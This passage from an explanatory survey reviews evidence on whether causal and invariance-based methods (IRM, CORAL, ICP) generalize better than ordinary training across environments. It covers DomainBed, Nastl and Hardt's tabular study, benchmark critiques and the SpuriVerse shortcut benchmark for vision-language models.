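- by accuracy on data from the test environment.

They do not consider the last option a valid way to compare methods, because a real user has no such data. The table gives test accuracy for four of the methods. CORAL trains a network whose features have the same means and covariances in every environment.

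| Method | All datasets, settings chosen on training environments | All datasets, settings chosen on test environment | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training environments | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

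Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however they chose the settings. IRM does much better than ERM only on Colored MNIST, and only with settings chosen on test data, which fits Kamath and colleagues' criticism of the original experiment. On the other six datasets, IRM averages about one point less than ERM with the first way of choosing settings and almost two points less with the last. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

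ERM did well partly because it used a larger network than most earlier work, careful tuning and data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images. On the five datasets of ordinary pictures, DomainBed crops and flips images, alters their colors and turns some gray. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. It is a weaker form of Wang and colleagues' causal invariant transformations, since someone has to judge which changes leave the label intact. The ERM baseline therefore already uses some knowledge about shortcuts.

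The datasets also favor ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. A penalty on relations that vary across environments therefore has little to correct in such data.

Average accuracy can hide failures in the cases that the theory is about. In Colored MNIST, only one of the three environments reverses the link between color and label, so a classifier that is right 73% of the time in the other two and 10% of the time in that one still averages 52%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), which uses independence constraints from a causal graph, reports average accuracy similar to that of other methods on real datasets, but higher accuracy in the worst environment.

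The DomainBed comparison is now dated, but its main finding held for several years. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) still describes most methods as no better than simple baselines. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports better results on DomainBed than earlier methods. Its network separates object features from environment features at an early layer, but it is also trained on randomly altered image styles, so part of the gain may come from this augmentation.

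### Predicting from causes on 16 tabular tasks

IRM may fail to find the invariant features, so we cannot judge from its results whether causal features would predict better if we knew them. Nastl and Hardt tested this more directly in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), first released as *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*. They used 16 classification tasks whose variables each have a clear meaning, drawn from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

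They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the variables. A variable counts as causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. The wider "arguably causal" group adds variables that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them. A third group contains likely effects of the label.

One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with environments that differ by race. Of 25 variables, Nastl and Hardt classed four as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal group has 17 variables, including obesity and diet. Diet is not classed as causal because people with diabetes often change what they eat. Six variables, such as high blood pressure, are likely effects of diabetes.

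They trained standard models on each group, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, and chose the settings without data from the test environment. The main results were:

- Models with all variables had the highest accuracy in both training and test environments in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error.
- The arguably causal variables did at least as well as the causal ones in all 16 tasks, again within the margin of error.
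- The drop in accuracy between environments was significantly smaller with all variables than with the causal ones in seven tasks.
- In all five tasks with likely effects of the label, adding them to the causal variables improved accuracy in the test environment.

Models using only causal variables had a smaller drop in accuracy than models using all variables in only one of the 16 tasks, hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted the more common label. Models using only causal variables essentially did this in seven of the 16 tasks. Nastl and Hardt chose the causal variables so cautiously that they probably left out many true causes. For hospital mortality, they kept five of 7,491 variables.

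The arguably causal group has the opposite problem because it is nearly the full set. It contains 39 of the 40 variables for predicting sepsis and 25 of the 28 for predicting food stamp use. The study is good evidence that restricting a model to well-established causes works poorly on such data, but weaker evidence about the complete set of causal parents, which nobody knows for these tasks.

Methods that look for causes or invariance did not do better. In the eight tasks with enough training environments for IRM, V-REx and three related methods, none of the five improved on a standard model with the arguably causal variables. The PC algorithm selected at least one variable as a cause in four of 14 tasks, and ICP did so in one of six. In the unemployment task, the variables PC selected as causes included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly an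 effect.

Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random groups of variables per task to check whether a few wrong labels could explain the results. Almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Leaving out the variable for which skill the question tested raised accuracy in the test environment, although that skill is clearly a cause.

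### Were the labels wrong, or the shifts too mild?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined the three tasks in which causal variables did worst relative to the full set. Many of the variables classified as causal had the least stable relation to the label, including race and place of birth in the task of predicting income. Many of the other variables hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal classifications were wrong or unmeasured variables affected both the supposed causes and the label.

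Another possible explanation is that the causal effect itself differs between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which seem to have helped students much more in Tennessee than in California. The measure of stability may also be misleading, because it is calculated separately for each variable and can make a true cause look unstable, as we saw with two correlated causes.

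All these explanations except the last imply that the theorems' conditions fail in these datasets. Nastl and Hardt agree, and say they question how realistic the assumptions are, not the theory. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that the study should have checked whether each variable was stable before using it. But checking against the test environment would require labels that a real user lacks. Checking across training environments is possible, and is roughly what ICP does.

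The causal labels do seem to carry some information. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) presents a method that learns simple rules from variables with an invariant relation to the prediction target. On six of the tasks, the method tended to keep adding variables labeled causal as its rules grew longer, while the version without the invariance requirement sometimes stopped adding them.

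Both sides agree that causal predictors need a strong shift to come out ahead. Machlanski and colleagues simulated

Y = aX + s(b·R) + noise,

where X is the causal feature, R contains the other features, and s is 1 in training. The model with all features did better when s stayed at 1, and the model with only X did better when s changed to −1.

We can calculate how large the shift must be in a simple case with a = 1, a single other feature with b = 1, and independent inputs and noise with variance 1. The model with both features has an expected squared error of (s − 1)² + 1, and the model with only X has s² + 1. The first error is lower whenever s is above 1/2, so the other feature can lose almost half its effect before ignoring it is better. However, if we read this formula as a structural equation, R is also a cause of Y, so the simulation is about stable and unstable features, whether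 or not they are causes.

Nastl and Hardt name two medical tasks where earlier work suggests that causal methods help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. In both, people know in advance that some relation in the recorded data is likely to stop holding.

### Benchmarks in which shortcuts help

Models with higher accuracy in the training environments often have higher accuracy in the test environment too. Researchers call this accuracy on the line, because the models lie near a rising line when we plot one accuracy against the other. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark with this pattern is unsuitable for testing whether a method removes shortcuts.

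An example based on Colored MNIST shows why. Suppose a classifier judges some images by shape, which is right 75% of the time in every environment, and the rest by color, which is right 85% of the time in training. The last two columns give its accuracy in two possible test environments.

| Share of images judged by color | Training | Test, color right 80% of the time | Test, color right 10% of the time |
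|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 80% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 85% | 80% | 10% |

In the first test environment, color predicts the label less reliably than in training but still better than shape does, so the classifier that relies most on color scores highest and a method that removes this shortcut appears to fail. Removing the shortcut helps only in the second test environment, where the accuracies move in opposite directions.

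The pattern also depends on which models we compare. Suppose they all classify half the images by color but differ in how well they recognize shapes. A model with 75% accuracy on shape then scores five points higher in every column, including the last, than a model with 65%. Accuracy on the line can therefore appear even when color is harmful, if the models rely on it equally. The test is most informative for models that differ in how much they use the shortcut.

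Salaudeen and colleagues applied their test to datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of tasks with real-world shifts. Many of the image datasets failed the test, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). By the calculation above, Colored MNIST meets the condition when the test environment reverses the colors. Salaudeen and colleagues also found harmful shortcuts in Civil Comments, a collection of two million public comments from news sites.

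Stanford HAI also describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment. A model that uses the tube as a shortcut can score well on similar X-rays but miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

Averaging can hide such patients even in a benchmark that seems harmless. In the first test environment of the table, color is misleading in one image out of five. As the classifier relies more on color, its overall accuracy rises, but its accuracy on those images falls from 75% to 37.5% and then to zero. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding groups of test examples like these. In widely used benchmarks, it found groups in which models with higher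 training-environment accuracy did worse, and some of these groups contained over half the test data. Such a search will find some examples by chance, but the examples in each group also had related content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

This critique weakens the conclusion that removing shortcuts is useless, but it does not show that IRM or causal discovery would succeed on better benchmarks. On Colored MNIST, where removing the shortcut clearly helps, finding good settings for IRM still required test data.

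### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images after training on very large collections of pictures and text. Nobody can list all the shortcuts in so much data, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, in four steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks. It answered 11,225 of them incorrectly.
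2. They asked GPT-4o which errors a shortcut could explain. It selected 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these.
3. For each accepted error, they generated ten images with the suspected shortcut and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all 20.
4. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the images with the shortcut.

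For example, a model may say that it is raining because a person holds an umbrella, although the picture shows sunshine.

All 15 models in the study scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the 124 original questions, with the best reaching 37.9%. On other questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a historical baseline and only weak evidence of how models from late 2026 would perform.

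The selection method exaggerates the difference. The benchmark consists of questions that GPT-4o had already answered incorrectly, and other models may share its weaknesses. Scores on the generated images with shortcuts, which are a fairer test, ranged from 23% to 51%. But step 4 also lets in some false cases. Because each group has only ten images, a case would still pass about 35% of the time if the shortcut had no effect and three models each answered half the questions correctly, with independent errors.

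Warning a model about misleading features helped more than asking it to reason step by step. The warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions from 16% to 42%, and a small Qwen model's from 38% to 52%.

Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others. The table gives their accuracy on the original questions for the unseen shortcuts and on ordinary questions.

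| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen shortcuts | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen shortcuts | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original questions with shortcuts | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with shortcuts | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |
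| Ordinary questions only | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |

The gains on unseen shortcuts are large, but each test set contains only about 25 such shortcuts. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of using the whole scene, and that part of their ordinary accuracy had come from shortcuts.

The models may instead have learned to reject the most obvious answer. In every generated training image, the shortcut points to a wrong answer, so this rule would work well on the unseen shortcuts and badly on ordinary questions. The results in the table fit both explanations. Training on matched images with and without the shortcut would help distinguish them, because rejecting the obvious answer would fail on the images without it.

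The loss on ordinary questions can also lower average accuracy. With the generated images, Llama gains 38 points on misleading questions and loses 17 on ordinary ones. Its average accuracy rises only if more than about 30% of the questions are misleading, and Qwen's rises only if more than about 24% are. The 194 errors that reviewers accepted are 0.3% of the questions that Yang and colleagues started with. This is a low estimate of the share of misleading questions, because it counts only those on which GPT-4o failed, but the true share is probably still far below 24%.

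### Does pretraining replace causal assumptions?

Broad pretraining can reduce the use of shortcuts without any causal assumption, because it covers more environments. In the running example, Y = X1 + e and X2 = sY + h. If ordinary regression uses pooled data from many environments in which s has mean 1 and variance V, the weight on the shortcut X2 is 1/(2 + 2V), which falls as V grows. The weight on the cause X1 is one minus the weight on X2. The table gives the squared error at three test values of s.

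| Variance of s in training | Weight on X2 | Error at s = 1 | Error at s = −1 | Error at s = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 21.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Causal predictor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More varied data move ordinary regression toward the causal predictor, even though regression ignores the environment labels. If s averaged zero, regression would give X2 no weight. But as long as the shortcut's correlation with the target has the same sign in most environments, regression still relies on it somewhat, and its error grows without limit as s becomes more extreme. Umbrellas are a shortcut of this kind, since even a large collection of photographs will probably show them mostly in the rain.

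Pretraining therefore replaces an assumption about causes with the assumption that future conditions resemble the mix in the training data. This is often reasonable and easier to satisfy than the conditions for recovering a causal graph, but it provides no worst-case guarantee outside that mix. Fine-tuning on narrower data can also bring shortcuts back, as it did for the pretrained network on Waterbirds.

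Broad pretraining data also makes evaluation harder. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's protocol does not settle how to treat pretrained weights, which may contain information about the test environment. If a network was pretrained on millions of web images, those images probably included sketches and cartoons. A high score on the sketches in PACS may then reflect that training rather than an ability to generalize to new environments.
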